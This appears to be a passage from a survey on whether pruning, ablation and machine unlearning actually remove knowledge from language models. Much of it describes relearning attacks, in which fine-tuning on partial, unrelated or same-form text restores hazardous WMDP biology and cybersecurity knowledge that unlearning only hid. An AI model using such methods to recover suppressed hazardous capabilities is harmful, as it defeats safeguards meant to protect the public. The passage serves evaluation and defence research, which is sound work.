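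Pruning in small steps, to catch any backups, worked only slightly better than pruning all at once, so either backups played a minor part or the ranking was bad at finding them. Pochinkov and Schoots also ask whether the pruned model lost its knowledge of programming or just its ability to handle text laid out like code. A drop in accuracy can't distinguish the two.

### Recovery without any training

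Some of the compensation for a missing part happens before any weights change. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this in a 7-billion-weight language model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays, and measured how much each layer directly raised or lowered the score of the model's preferred next word. They then ablated (disabled) one attention layer while the model ran, by replacing its output with its output from an unrelated prompt.

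In one example, they ablated attention layer 18, and layer 20 then contributed much more to the preferred word than before. Some late feed-forward layers that had been pushing that word's score down now did so less. The compensation was usually partial, so ablation still did harm on average, but less than the layer's direct contribution would suggest. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), by Rushing and Nanda, extended the work to single attention heads and general training text. They found self-repair in many later layers of several models, but it was noisy and varied a lot from head to head.

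It is tempting to see a spare copy of the skill in this. In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offered a different explanation. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether simple statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the effect on the answer. Instead of just deleting this core, they turned its signal down in steps, from its normal value (λ = 1) through neutral (λ = 0) to the value it would have for the opposite answer (λ = −1). They then measured how much each later component contributed to the right answer, and found that it roughly followed a straight line:

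contribution = own + γλ,

where "own" is what the component adds when the core is neutral, and γ is a fixed number.

If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, which opposes the core even when nothing is wrong. Suppose the core adds 5 to the right answer's score, a counterweight subtracts 2, and the rest of the model adds 4, for a total of 7. If the core goes neutral, the contributions of both the core and the counterweight fall to 0, leaving a total of 4. The score drops by 3 instead of 5, which looks like repair even though no component has taken over the core's job.

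Of the 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three settings of the core also predicted the results at two settings in between fairly well. A component that switched on only after the core failed would have produced a bend, so this result is good evidence against emergency backups in this task. But in these four models Ahmad and colleagues tested only true-or-false judgments, and they chose components whose outputs were visibly connected to words for truth and falsehood. They also tested whether the much smaller GPT-2 Small could work out which of two people a sentence refers to, and seven of the ten attention heads they could test followed the rule. They say their account may not carry over to tasks in which a model writes longer text.

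If they are right, a small drop after ablation is weak evidence that the skill has a copy elsewhere, because a component that counterbalances the removed part can reduce the loss without holding any of the missing knowledge. The drop may also understate how much the removed part contributed. Neither kind of compensation can explain DistilBERT's recovery. Self-repair takes effect as soon as the model runs, so the F1 of 0.034 already included any compensation from the surviving neurons, and the rise to 0.915 came from retraining.

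## Retraining on half of the forgotten facts to test for the rest

The place-name experiment couldn't rule out that retraining had taught the skill again, because the retraining sentences contained the answers. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoid this problem for knowledge that consists of separate facts. They make a model unlearn a collection of unrelated facts and divide those facts at random into two sets, T and V. Then they retrain the model on T and test it on V. If knowing T doesn't help the model guess V, anything it gets right about V beyond lucky guesses must have been in its weights before retraining.

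The two sets don't have to be equal. Deeb and Roger retrained on four fifths of the facts and tested on the remaining fifth.

### What it means to erase a fact

Their definition of erasure depends on what would have happened if the fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 instead, the training text would have given that year, and training would have produced slightly different weights. For unlearning to erase the answer, this difference has to disappear. The unlearned weights may still vary by chance from one training run to the next, but nobody could use them to work out which year was the true one. If Y is the answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure, the condition is

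I(U(θ), Y) = 0.

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. When two years are equally likely, knowing the right one provides one bit of information. If someone with full access to the unlearned weights could name the right year 90% of the time, the weights would contain at least 0.53 bits about it. An accuracy of 10% would be just as informative, because picking the other year would be right 90% of the time. So a model that gets the answer wrong more often than it would by chance has not erased the answer.

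The definition applies only to questions that are practically impossible to guess. General knowledge rules out 1200 as the year the WHO was founded, but not 1949. The definition also covers the model as a whole, so zero mutual information means that no region holds the answer, but a positive amount doesn't show which region does.

Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a large model, since that would require training it many times with different answers. Some researchers measure information in the activations instead. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) divides the information about an answer in the original model's activations into a part that unlearning removed and a part that the unlearned model still shares. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) derives separate bounds for the output and the hidden activations. Under these bounds, the output can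 contain almost no information about the answer while the activations still encode it.

Inspecting a model's activations can miss knowledge that its weights contain. Deeb and Roger point out that probes, which are simple classifiers trained on activations, do badly on models unlearned with RMU, even though carefully written prompts can still extract the knowledge. This is a good reason to retrain the model instead of only inspecting it.

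### Why T cannot reteach V

A common alternative is to retrain a model on the forgotten facts and count how many steps it needs to relearn them. Deeb and Roger object that this test has no reliable baseline. If the facts return after 50 steps, it isn't clear whether that is fast enough to show that the model had kept them. When the facts in T and V are independent, the researcher can retrain for much longer, because training on T never reveals the answers in V.

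Retraining on T can help the model recall the facts in V because the unlearning procedure acted on both sets together. If the procedure left the facts in place and only made the model stop producing them, retraining on T can undo that change for V too. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post about the paper, Roger wrote that the retraining should make the model "try" to answer. Trying will help with V only if the weights still contain those facts.

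This reasoning requires the facts to be independent, meaning that training on T must not improve the score on V for a model that never learned either set. Deeb and Roger checked this with invented birthdays by retraining a model that had never seen any of them. The highest accuracy they got on V was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four choices. Some of that gap may come from choosing the best result of several attempts.

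### The experiments on Llama 3 8B

Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, and used four sets of facts:

- Years: events of the twentieth century and when they happened.
- MMLU: a standard exam for language models, whose 57 subjects they grouped into ten categories. Four categories served as T, one as V, and the other five as the retain set.
- WMDP-Deduped: 785 questions on biology and cybersecurity, left over after they filtered 3,260 WMDP questions for overlap.
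- Random Birthdays: invented names with random birth years, which they first taught the model by fine-tuning.

In each case T had 628 questions and V had 157. The model unlearned the facts as plain sentences, but the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions. Deeb and Roger repeated the retraining with two different choices of V and averaged the results. They also tried six learning rates, checked the model after each of six epochs, and kept the best scores on V. This favours the attacker, which is reasonable when testing whether anyone could get the facts back.

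The tests covered RMU and two other unlearning methods. One, called gradient difference, combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. The other, called random incorrect answer, trains the model on sentences that state wrong answers. In the main comparison, unlearning could reduce accuracy on the retain set by at most 5% of its original value, so that a method couldn't succeed just by ruining the model.

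The outcome measure is the recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after retraining on T divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining. The original model needs the same retraining because training on T also teaches the multiple-choice format, which could raise accuracy without restoring any of the forgotten facts.

For all three sets of facts learned in pretraining (the original training on a huge body of text), the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. The authors believe unlearning hid most of the information rather than removing it.

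The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because even a model that knows nothing gets a quarter of the questions right by guessing. Suppose the original model scores 65% after retraining. A recovery rate of 88% then means the unlearned model scores about 57%. These scores are 40 and 32 points above the guessing level of 25%, so about 80% of the measurable knowledge has returned.

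Retraining recovered the forgotten facts even without the limit on damage to the retained knowledge. When Deeb and Roger made RMU so aggressive on Years that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining on T still brought accuracy on V back to a high level. They also tried RepNoise, a method designed to make a model hard to fine-tune on harmful material. After a longer search for good retraining settings, they reached about the same accuracy as fine-tuning the original model.

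### Facts learned later were easier to remove

For the invented birthdays, the recovery rate was still high after RMU, but it was under 35% after gradient difference and random incorrect answer. A model that has learned the birthdays scores close to 100%, so this rate corresponds to an accuracy below about 35%. The model that had never seen them reached 31.2%, so there is little sign that the birthdays survived these two methods.

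The first version of the paper reported the opposite result, that retraining did recover the birthdays. But its list accidentally repeated some names with different birth years. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery after gradient difference and random incorrect answer disappeared. It isn't obvious why a few repeated names mattered so much, but the change shows that the test can be sensitive to small flaws in the data.

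A later replication is harder to interpret. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) ran the test on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Zephyr-7B, another open model. The table shows percent accuracy after unlearning and then after retraining on T.

| Method | Birthdays, Llama | Birthdays, Zephyr | Years, Llama | Years, Zephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning or retraining | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.2 | 56.3 |
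| Gradient difference | 64.9 → 80.2 | 32.5 → 46.5 | 25.9 → 68.3 | 26.0 → 58.9 |
| RMU | 36.3 → 88.5 | 46.5 → 54.1 | 24.2 → 68.3 | 20.9 → 59.5 |
| Random incorrect answer | 61.7 → 73.8 | 35.7 → 47.5 | 18.3 → 65.8 | 24.1 → 58.9 |

Accuracy on Years ended up above its original level in all six cases, possibly because the original models in the table had not been retrained on T. On Zephyr, accuracy on the birthdays recovered to only about half its original level, so the contrast between the two kinds of knowledge is still clear. On Llama it is much weaker. Gradient difference and random incorrect answer had left most of the birthdays accessible, so those two results provide little evidence about hidden facts. But plain gradient ascent cut accuracy on the birthdays to 23.5%, and retraining brought it back to 87.2%, which doesn't fit well with Deeb and Roger's finding. The old list with duplicate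 names might explain this, but Guo and colleagues don't say which version they used.

After random-incorrect-answer unlearning on Years, Llama also scored somewhat below chance, with 18.3% of answers right. A model that avoids the right answers must have some information about them, so this score is not a sign of unusually thorough forgetting. Accuracy later rose to 65.8%.

Comparing birthdays with historical dates has another weakness, since the facts differ in more than when the model learned them. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, made a closer comparison in two models that handle images as well as text. They matched real faces and landmarks with invented ones that they had added by fine-tuning. Under the same unlearning settings, the fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within the first epoch, while the pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly.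 This supports the idea that late additions are easier to undo, although it shows only how fast knowledge disappears, not whether it can return.

Chew and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. Facts added by fine-tuning can be removed perfectly by restoring the weights from just before the fine-tuning, which never contained those facts and still have everything else. No such earlier weights exist for facts learned in pretraining. Under the assumptions of their proof, forgetting those facts always makes the model lose some other knowledge.

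This may also explain why RMU was the exception in Deeb and Roger's experiment. Gradient difference reverses the kind of training that taught the model the birthdays, so it could push the weights back towards their earlier values. RMU pushes activations towards a random vector, which has no particular connection to the model's state before it learned the birthdays. This explanation is a guess, and the low recovery after RMU on Zephyr counts against it.

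Tests on invented facts can overstate how well a method makes hazardous knowledge unrecoverable. Deeb and Roger recommend testing on knowledge from pretraining.

### Birthdays hidden by the second half of the layers

Deeb and Roger worried that their test might work only when a model hides facts crudely, for example by refusing to recall any birthday. So they built a model that had to hide some birthdays and still recall others. The result also bears directly on claims about localization, because they controlled where in the model the facts went.

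The researchers first froze the second half of the model's layers and trained the first half on invented birthdays until accuracy reached 98%. Then they froze the first half and used gradient difference to train the second half to suppress some of the birthdays. The retain set consisted of other invented birthdays, so the model had to learn which people's birthdays to withhold. This took many attempts. In the best version, accuracy was 35% on the birthdays to forget and 82% on those to keep.

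Retraining on T quickly raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%, about the same as for the birthdays the model was supposed to keep. Retraining therefore seems to have reversed the hiding almost completely.

Before the unlearning, the model's second half had exactly the weights of a model that had never seen the birthdays. All the new information was in the first half, where the unlearning changed no weights. The skill was confined by construction to a known site, and it still came back. So a skill's return doesn't show that it was never localized, at least when the removal was an unlearning procedure that may not have reached the storage site.

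The recovery on V shows that changing the second half of the model hadn't removed the birthdays. That half had learned to suppress them, but someone who didn't know how Deeb and Roger had built the model might conclude that it had stored them, because changing only that half made them disappear. The recovery counts against that conclusion, but it can't show whether the facts sit in one layer or are spread over the whole network.

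Half of a model is a very large region, so "localized" here means little more than "not in the other half". Gradient difference also uses the true birth years to make them less likely, so the second half may have absorbed some information about the answers during unlearning. A useful check would be to restore the first half to its values from before the model learned the birthdays, then retrain on T. If accuracy on V stayed near 31%, the first half was the only place that held the birthdays. Deeb and Roger also say it is unclear how well their result carries over to more natural cases of hidden knowledge.

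### What T and V have in common

Later work has tried to explain why retraining on some forgotten facts restores unrelated ones. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suggest that unlearning creates a shared inhibitor, a mechanism that suppresses all the forgotten material at once, and that retraining on any part of the material removes the inhibitor for everything. They reproduced the effect in a classifier with only 145 weights, trained to recognize clusters of points on a plane. After the classifier had unlearned two groups of clusters, A and B, retraining it on B raised its accuracy on A from 2% to 93%. The effect was weaker when the groups overlapped less.

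Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the shared part in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. A few directions accounted for most of the variation across the forget set. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along these dominant directions, and retraining on T often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change along the minor directions, where the activations vary little.

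They derived an approximate formula for this, on the simplifying assumption that the network responds linearly to small changes in its weights. If σ² is the variance of the activations along some direction, the share of the change that n steps of retraining reverse is about

1 − exp(−cσ²n),

where c is a constant. Suppose that enough steps have passed to reverse 95% of the change along a dominant direction. Along a direction with one hundredth of the variance, the same number of steps would reverse only about 3%. The shared directions come back first, and they serve V as much as T, much as in the early networks with overlapping inputs.

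The form of the sentences may be part of what the facts share. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests on invented authors, retraining on questions worded like the forgotten ones but about other people restored more of the forgotten knowledge than retraining on differently worded questions about the same people. The questions in T and V have the same multiple-choice format, and within each of the birthday and date sets they are worded almost identically. Questions about unrelated facts can therefore still be very similar as inputs to the model.

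### When the facts do not return

Deeb and Roger say that a failed recovery doesn't prove erasure. The test relies on retraining with T to undo whatever hides V. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, training on some facts might not recover the others, even though the model still contained them.

Qian and colleagues deliberately built something close to this with layered unlearning, a method that divides the forget set into groups and unlearns them in stages. The model must first forget group A while keeping B and C, which forces it to develop an inhibitor for A alone. It then forgets A and B while keeping C, and finally forgets all three. They applied this to WMDP with Zephyr-7B, using RMU at each stage, and then retrained the model on multiple-choice questions from group C. Accuracy on A was 26%, about what guessing would give, compared with 43% after ordinary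 RMU.

When Qian and colleagues retrained on ordinary text associated with group C instead of multiple-choice questions, accuracy on group A reached 36%, so the earlier result isn't enough to conclude that the model had erased A. Retraining on questions from A brought C up to 50%, so the direction mattered too. Part of the gain from the ordinary text could be new learning, because the researchers divided the questions at random and text for one group may be useful for another. Still, the outcome depended on the choice of retraining data, which shouldn't happen if the facts were gone.

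Xiao and colleagues' method produced some of the lowest recovery scores so far. It removes the dominant directions before calculating what the model should unlearn, so that the changes fall mainly along the minor ones. On the cybersecurity part of WMDP, the original model scored 57.6%. After RMU, retraining on T raised accuracy on V from 28.7% to 54.6%. After the strongest combination of methods, retraining raised it only from 25.9% to 31.6%. Results on the biology part were similar. The original model scored 64.0%, and the model unlearned with the strongest combination scored 26.4% after retraining.

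Xiao and colleagues also compared models that began with nearly the same accuracy, because a model that forgets less at the start can appear to recover less. Adding their method to the best earlier one lowered the cybersecurity score after retraining from 38.9% to 32.6%. They also trained the unlearned model to copy the original model's activations on T, and accuracy on V stayed below 29% for both cybersecurity and biology. This is good evidence that the facts are hard to recover by training on T. But V contained only about 40 cybersecurity and 30 biology questions, and the researchers chose one of their settings partly based on the score after retraining.

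Their formula also suggests a reason not to call this erasure. Retraining is slow to reverse changes along minor directions, so the score will stay low if the facts are still in the model but hidden by such changes. Xiao and colleagues argue that even unlimited retraining on T wouldn't reconstruct the minor directions, because they differ from one example to the next. That would make the facts unavailable to someone who has only T, but the mutual information between the weights and the answers could still be well above zero. The same problem affects removals aimed at where researchers believe the facts are stored, some of which have also been tested this way.

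This test can refute a claim of erasure much more firmly than it can support one. If accuracy on V rises far above what a never-taught model can reach, the information was still in the weights, whatever the unlearning method had done.

The test also doesn't work for every kind of knowledge. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of a skill they couldn't divide into independent parts, because practice on one programming problem helps with the next. For this reason, they had to remove skill-based questions from WMDP, such as those about what a piece of code will return. The skills in the pruning experiments above, recognizing place names and calling software tools, are hard to divide for the same reason.

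## Recovery from text that does not contain the answers

A looser test than the split-half one retrains the model on text that leaves out the answers, without requiring separate facts. The text can be about the same subject as the forgotten material or about something else, like the unrelated associations in Harvey and Stone's experiment. If the answers come back, they probably came from the weights.

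### Missing book titles and a missing name

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) took a version of Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, that had learned all the TOFU profiles of invented authors, and used gradient ascent to make it forget ten of them. They then retrained it on text that named only one book by each of the ten, and tested whether it could name the others. For example, the text mentioned *Promise by the Seine*, and the model had to supply *Le Petit Sultan*. An answer counted only if it contained a missing title exactly, so "The Whispering Heart" was not accepted for *The Whisper of Hearts*.

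For a second test, they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the Harry Potter novels and on questions and fan discussions about them. They then unlearned this material by training the model on altered versions of the same text. Next, they retrained it on text from one of the novels, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". They tested the model by asking it to name this character from her description in ten questions.

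After light unlearning, retraining recovered the missing words more than 70% of the time in both tests. The success rate fell with longer unlearning, either because less of the knowledge was left or because it was harder to reach. On TOFU, success also dropped once retraining went past 40 steps. In one case, the model gave a nonsense title after 15 steps, the right title after 30, and "Promise by the River Algiers" after 48, which looks like a garbled version of the title in the retraining text. Measuring only once, after a fixed number of steps, can therefore miss knowledge that an earlier measurement would have detected.

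As a control, Hu and colleagues also trained an ordinary Phi-1.5 on the same text without first training it on the invented authors. It produced none of the missing titles. A model that had learned the authors and then unlearned them for 30 steps produced 40% of the titles after 30 steps of retraining. Those titles must have come from its weights, because the control produced none after training on the text alone.

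The Hermione test has no such control, and one would be hard to make because Llama-2-7B had already learned about Harry Potter from its general training text. But the researchers ran this control for a related experiment, in which a model memorized passages from one of the novels, unlearned them, and was then trained on general facts about the main characters. After this retraining, its continuations of the passages were much closer to the original wording, at least for some unlearning methods. Training on the same facts didn't help a model that had never memorized the passages, and its overlap with the original wording went from 0.145 to 0.141.

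### Two names that belong together

To understand why this works, Hu and colleagues tested a simpler case. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on long lists of common first names until it could recite them, with the pair "Anthony Mark" repeated at several places. They then made the model unlearn the lists until it never produced the pair. Next, they retrained it on the beginnings of the same lists, each cut off at "Anthony", so "Mark" never appeared in the retraining text. Finally, they tested it on 100 new sequences of names ending in "Anthony". The table shows how often the model produced the pair.

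| Retraining steps | Pair in training once | 3 times | 5 times | 7 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

Hu and colleagues argue that making the words of the forget set less likely leaves the associations between them in place, so restoring one word can restore its partner. The results in the table fit this explanation, since the pair came back more easily when the model had seen it more often. A control that had never been taught the pair again scored 0%.

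The test prompts already ended with "Anthony", so the effect can't come only from getting the model to write that name again. Retraining must have changed how the model responded to it. Some of the effect didn't depend on the name, since training on a list of female names brought the pair back in 20% of tests, and training on gibberish did so in 9%.

### Background text and ordinary web pages

Hu and colleagues also tested hazardous knowledge. After gradient ascent, a model answered 24.7% of the WMDP multiple-choice questions correctly, about what guessing would give. Training on English background text, screened to exclude the answers, raised this to 47.8%. Similar text in German raised it to 43.8%, and gibberish only to 25.1%. These results are weaker evidence than the TOFU titles because they report no control model that was never taught the material, and background text on a subject may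 help a model rule out wrong choices.

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024) used text that was not chosen for its subject. They unlearned WMDP material from two models with RMU and with LLMU, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's behaviour on a retain set. Then they fine-tuned the models on OpenWebText, a large collection of ordinary web pages. The table shows percent accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning, and after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning.

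| Model and method | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 66.3 → 18.5 → 66.2 | 42.0 → 14.3 → 41.8 |
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 66.3 → 14.6 → 65.7 | 42.0 → 10.6 → 41.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, LLMU | 71.0 → 3.0 → 72.7 | 46.6 → 1.0 → 47.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, RMU | 71.0 → 10.8 → 72.0 | 46.6 → 6.0 → 46.8 |

In all eight cases, accuracy ended within two percentage points of its original level, and 100 steps were usually enough. Web pages contain some biology, but if the model were learning the subject from them, there would be no particular reason to expect its accuracy to end so close to the original every time.

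Some of this improvement came from the models simply answering again. The unlearned models scored below the guessing level of 25% because they often gave no usable answer. When Zephyr answered a biology question after LLMU, it was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the original model. LLMU seems mainly to have stopped Zephyr from answering, though Zephyr may have answered only the easier questions. Llama after RMU is a better test of whether facts were recovered, because it was right only 29.6% of the time even when it answered. Fine-tuning on web pages still brought its accuracy back to 72.0%.

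### Shared topic or shared sentence form

Training on web pages restored almost all of the lost performance in one study, while training on gibberish restored almost none in the other. The studies used different methods and amounts of training, so their results aren't directly comparable, but they raise the question of what makes a text effective at restoring performance.

In *BLUR*, a benchmark from some of the same researchers, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) concluded that retraining text helps recovery more when it is close in topic to the forgotten material. They compared three kinds of text. For Harry Potter trivia, they used passages about Harry, passages about wizards and magic in general, and *lorem ipsum*, the meaningless filler used in page layouts. For facts about famous people, they used text about films and celebrities, text about car brands, and the same filler. The score is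 the share of the original model's answer that reappears, in the same order, in the new answer.

| Forgotten material and method | After unlearning | Close topic | Looser topic | Filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, gradient ascent | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| WMDP, gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Famous people, gradient ascent | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Famous people, NPO | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.10 |

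(NPO, or negative preference optimization, is a relative of gradient ascent whose push fades as the forget-set text becomes unlikely.)

The first two rows fit the conclusion well, but the last two don't. Text about car brands restored about as much knowledge of famous people as text about celebrities did. According to the paper, retraining raised the score in every case, but for famous people, retraining on filler lowered it under all three unlearning methods.

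Yoon and colleagues found that the comparison did not control for the amount of training. The benchmark ran once through each of the three texts, which differed in length, so a longer text gave the model more updates. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the ranking of the texts could depend on when training stopped. When Yoon and colleagues gave every text the same number of steps and took the best score along the way, the text closest in topic lost most of its advantage. For Harry Potter, even filler did about as well as the other texts. Taking the best score favours texts whose results fluctuate a lot, but it is reasonable for testing whether the knowledge can return at all.

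They attribute the recovery to sentence form, which they tested in the experiment on TOFU's invented authors mentioned earlier. They first made Llama-2-7B-chat unlearn ten authors. They tested it by giving details such as an author's birthplace and date of birth and asking for the full name. One retraining set contained questions about the unlearned authors in a different form, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other used the same form as the test, but asked for the full names of authors that the model was supposed to remember.

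To measure how alike two sentences are in form, they used

similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one),

where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces a single character. "Cat" and "cot" have a similarity of 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. The same-form set had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test items, compared with 0.23 for the same-topic set.

| Retraining steps | Names recovered, same topic | Names recovered, same form |
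|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0% | 20% |
| 23 | 0% | 80% |
| 35 | 0% | 70% |
| 47 | 0% | 70% |

As an unusually good control, Yoon and colleagues gave both sets to a model trained on the other 190 authors but never on these ten, and it recovered no names at any step. Its training had already included questions in the TOFU format, so practice with the format can't explain the result. The experiment covered only ten authors, so each name accounts for about ten percentage points.

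It is less clear that sentence form caused the recovery. The same-topic questions contained the forgotten names, but they gave the name and asked for another detail, while the test gave details and asked for the name. Only the same-form set gave the model practice in producing a name. Unlearning had also badly damaged answers about the authors the model was meant to remember. On questions about them, an unlearned model scored only 0.10 for overlap with the correct answers. The same-form questions were about those authors, so part of the recovery may have been general repair of this damage.

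The effect also appears with facts the model learned in pretraining, so it isn't limited to invented authors. In a test on Harry Potter trivia, retraining the model on questions of the same form about other fictional worlds restored the answers, sometimes to a higher score than before unlearning. Retraining it on text about Harry Potter had little effect, even though that text contained full or partial answers to five of the ten questions.

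Yoon and colleagues suggest that unlearning mostly suppresses the standard phrasing of an answer and has much less effect on the name inside it. When they supplied the answer up to the name, the unlearned model completed it correctly about 90% of the time. This needed no retraining, so it is good evidence that the names were hidden rather than erased. They also reworded the forget-set questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning, neither retraining on same-form questions nor supplying the opening of the answer recovered the names. But the rewording also made the retraining questions less like the forget set (similarity fell from 0.45 to 0.22), so retraining was a weaker test.

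Neither topic nor form fully explains the recovery. German background text restored performance on WMDP almost as well as English text, although it shared very little of the wording. Ordinary web pages shared neither the topic nor the form of the test questions.

### A shift that hides all the old facts at once

Palit and colleagues studied forgetting as a side effect of fine-tuning, and they describe how training on one set of facts can hide another set and later uncover it. In their main experiment, they trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on invented biographies. They split the possible answers to each question, such as where a person was born, into two halves. The 2,000 people in set A had answers from the first half, and the 2,000 in set B had answers from the second. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people, whose answers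 all came from the second half.

The model's recall of A went through three phases, although it never saw A again. Accuracy first fell to 12%, before the model had learned most of the new facts. It then partly recovered as the model learned the rest, and finally declined slowly. Even when accuracy was lowest, 86% of the facts in A still had their correct answer ranked first among first-half answers. The model still had the right associations, but it was ranking second-half answers above the correct ones.

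The researchers explain this with a simpler model, which represents each question *i* by a vector called a key:

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i.

Here μ is a direction that all the keys share, e_i is a direction specific to fact i, and α is how much the keys have in common. A weight matrix W₁ turns each key into a hidden state, h_i = W₁k_i. A normalization step rescales this state to a fixed length, and a second matrix turns the rescaled state into a score for each possible answer.

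When the model trains on the new facts, W₁ changes, and this also moves the hidden states of the old ones. If δ_b is the gradient of the error on new fact b with respect to its hidden state, and there are n new facts, an old fact a moves at the rate

dh_a/dt = −(1/n) Σ_b (k_b · k_a) δ_b.

The fact-specific directions are almost at right angles to each other, so k_b · k_a is close to α for every pair. That leaves

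dh_a/dt ≈ −α δ̄,

where δ̄ is the average of the δ_b. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on which old fact a is, so all the old hidden states move in the same direction at the same speed.

This common shift favours second-half answers, because all the new answers are in that half. Suppose that for some fact in A, the correct answer scores 6, the next-best first-half answer scores 4, and the best second-half answer scores 3. If the shift adds 5 to the second-half answers, the best of them scores 8 and the model gives that wrong answer. But the correct answer still scores higher than the other first-half answers, so removing the shift would make the model answer correctly again.

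Normalization is what makes training withdraw the shift. Since the hidden state has a fixed length, a larger shared part leaves less room for the part that is specific to each fact. This helps at first, because the specific parts of the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, those parts point to the right answers, and the shift gets in the way. If s is the size of the shift, then

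ds/dt = α√d · σ(σg_shared − s·g_own) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2),

where d is the number of units in the hidden state and σ is the size of the fact-specific part. The quantity g_shared measures how far the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the model's current guesses, and g_own measures the same for the fact-specific parts.

At the start, s is zero and g_shared is positive, so the shift grows. Soon g_shared falls to about zero, because the shared direction can pick out the right half of the answers but not the right answer within it. After that, the shift keeps growing while the model is confidently wrong about the new facts, because g_own is negative, and shrinks as the model learns them and g_own turns positive. Without normalization, the term with g_own disappears, so the shift does not shrink.

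Erosion, by contrast, occurs because each old fact also drifts a little in its own direction, and no comparable force reverses this drift. In the simple model, rehearsing 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest accuracy on the others from 17% to 50%, much as in the split-half test, but raised their final accuracy only from 54% to 62%. Rehearsing some facts therefore did little to stop the erosion of the others.

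### Removing one direction from each weight update

Palit and colleagues then tracked 422 facts that OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, had learned from ordinary text. They fine-tuned the model either on invented people with randomly assigned details or on real products and their manufacturers. At several points they compared each of its 112 weight matrices with the same matrix before fine-tuning. The change in a matrix is a sum of simple changes, each of which adds to the output along a single direction. They subtracted the largest of these from every matrix, without further training, and tested the old facts again. The starting accuracy was 87%.

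| New facts | Fine-tuning steps | As trained | Largest direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% |

The removed part was only about 15% of the squared size of a typical change, yet taking it out restored most of the lost facts. It also lowered accuracy on the new facts, which for invented people fell from 90% to 40% at 400 steps. For real products, the edited model was more accurate on the old facts than the ordinary model ever was at the same accuracy on the new ones, so the edit didn't simply return the model to an earlier stage of fine-tuning.

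With the products, recall of the old facts kept declining and never recovered by itself, even though most of the facts were still there. This makes the products the more instructive case, because such a steady decline looks like erasure. Palit and colleagues think recall kept declining because the type of product is a clue to its manufacturer, so the shared direction stays useful and training does not undo the shift. However, the two sets of new facts also differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

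### How much of this applies to unlearning

Palit and colleagues did not study deliberate unlearning, but it probably also creates a common shift. The items in a forget set usually have a similar form, so their keys should overlap, and gradient ascent would then push many of them the same way. RMU nearly does this by design, since it gives all forget-set text the same random target. The dominant directions that Xiao and colleagues found and the shared inhibitor that Qian and colleagues proposed may be the same thing. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) report that either fine-tuning on ten unrelated examples or removing specific directions from the activations recovered most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had suppressed.

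The mechanism could also reconcile the findings about topic and form. In the equation for dh_a/dt, the effect of a training example on a forgotten fact depends on how much their keys overlap. A shared form or a shared topic could increase that overlap. In their TOFU experiment, Yoon and colleagues found that training on the same-form questions pushed the weights in nearly the same direction as training on the forgotten answers. The direction was much less similar for the same-topic questions.

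The explanation of the recovery is harder to apply to unlearning. In Palit and colleagues' experiments, the same training both created and removed the shift. After unlearning, the retraining is a separate process with different data, and it should remove the shift only if the shift makes the model worse at predicting the retraining text. That might be true of ordinary web pages and not of gibberish, but this is a guess.

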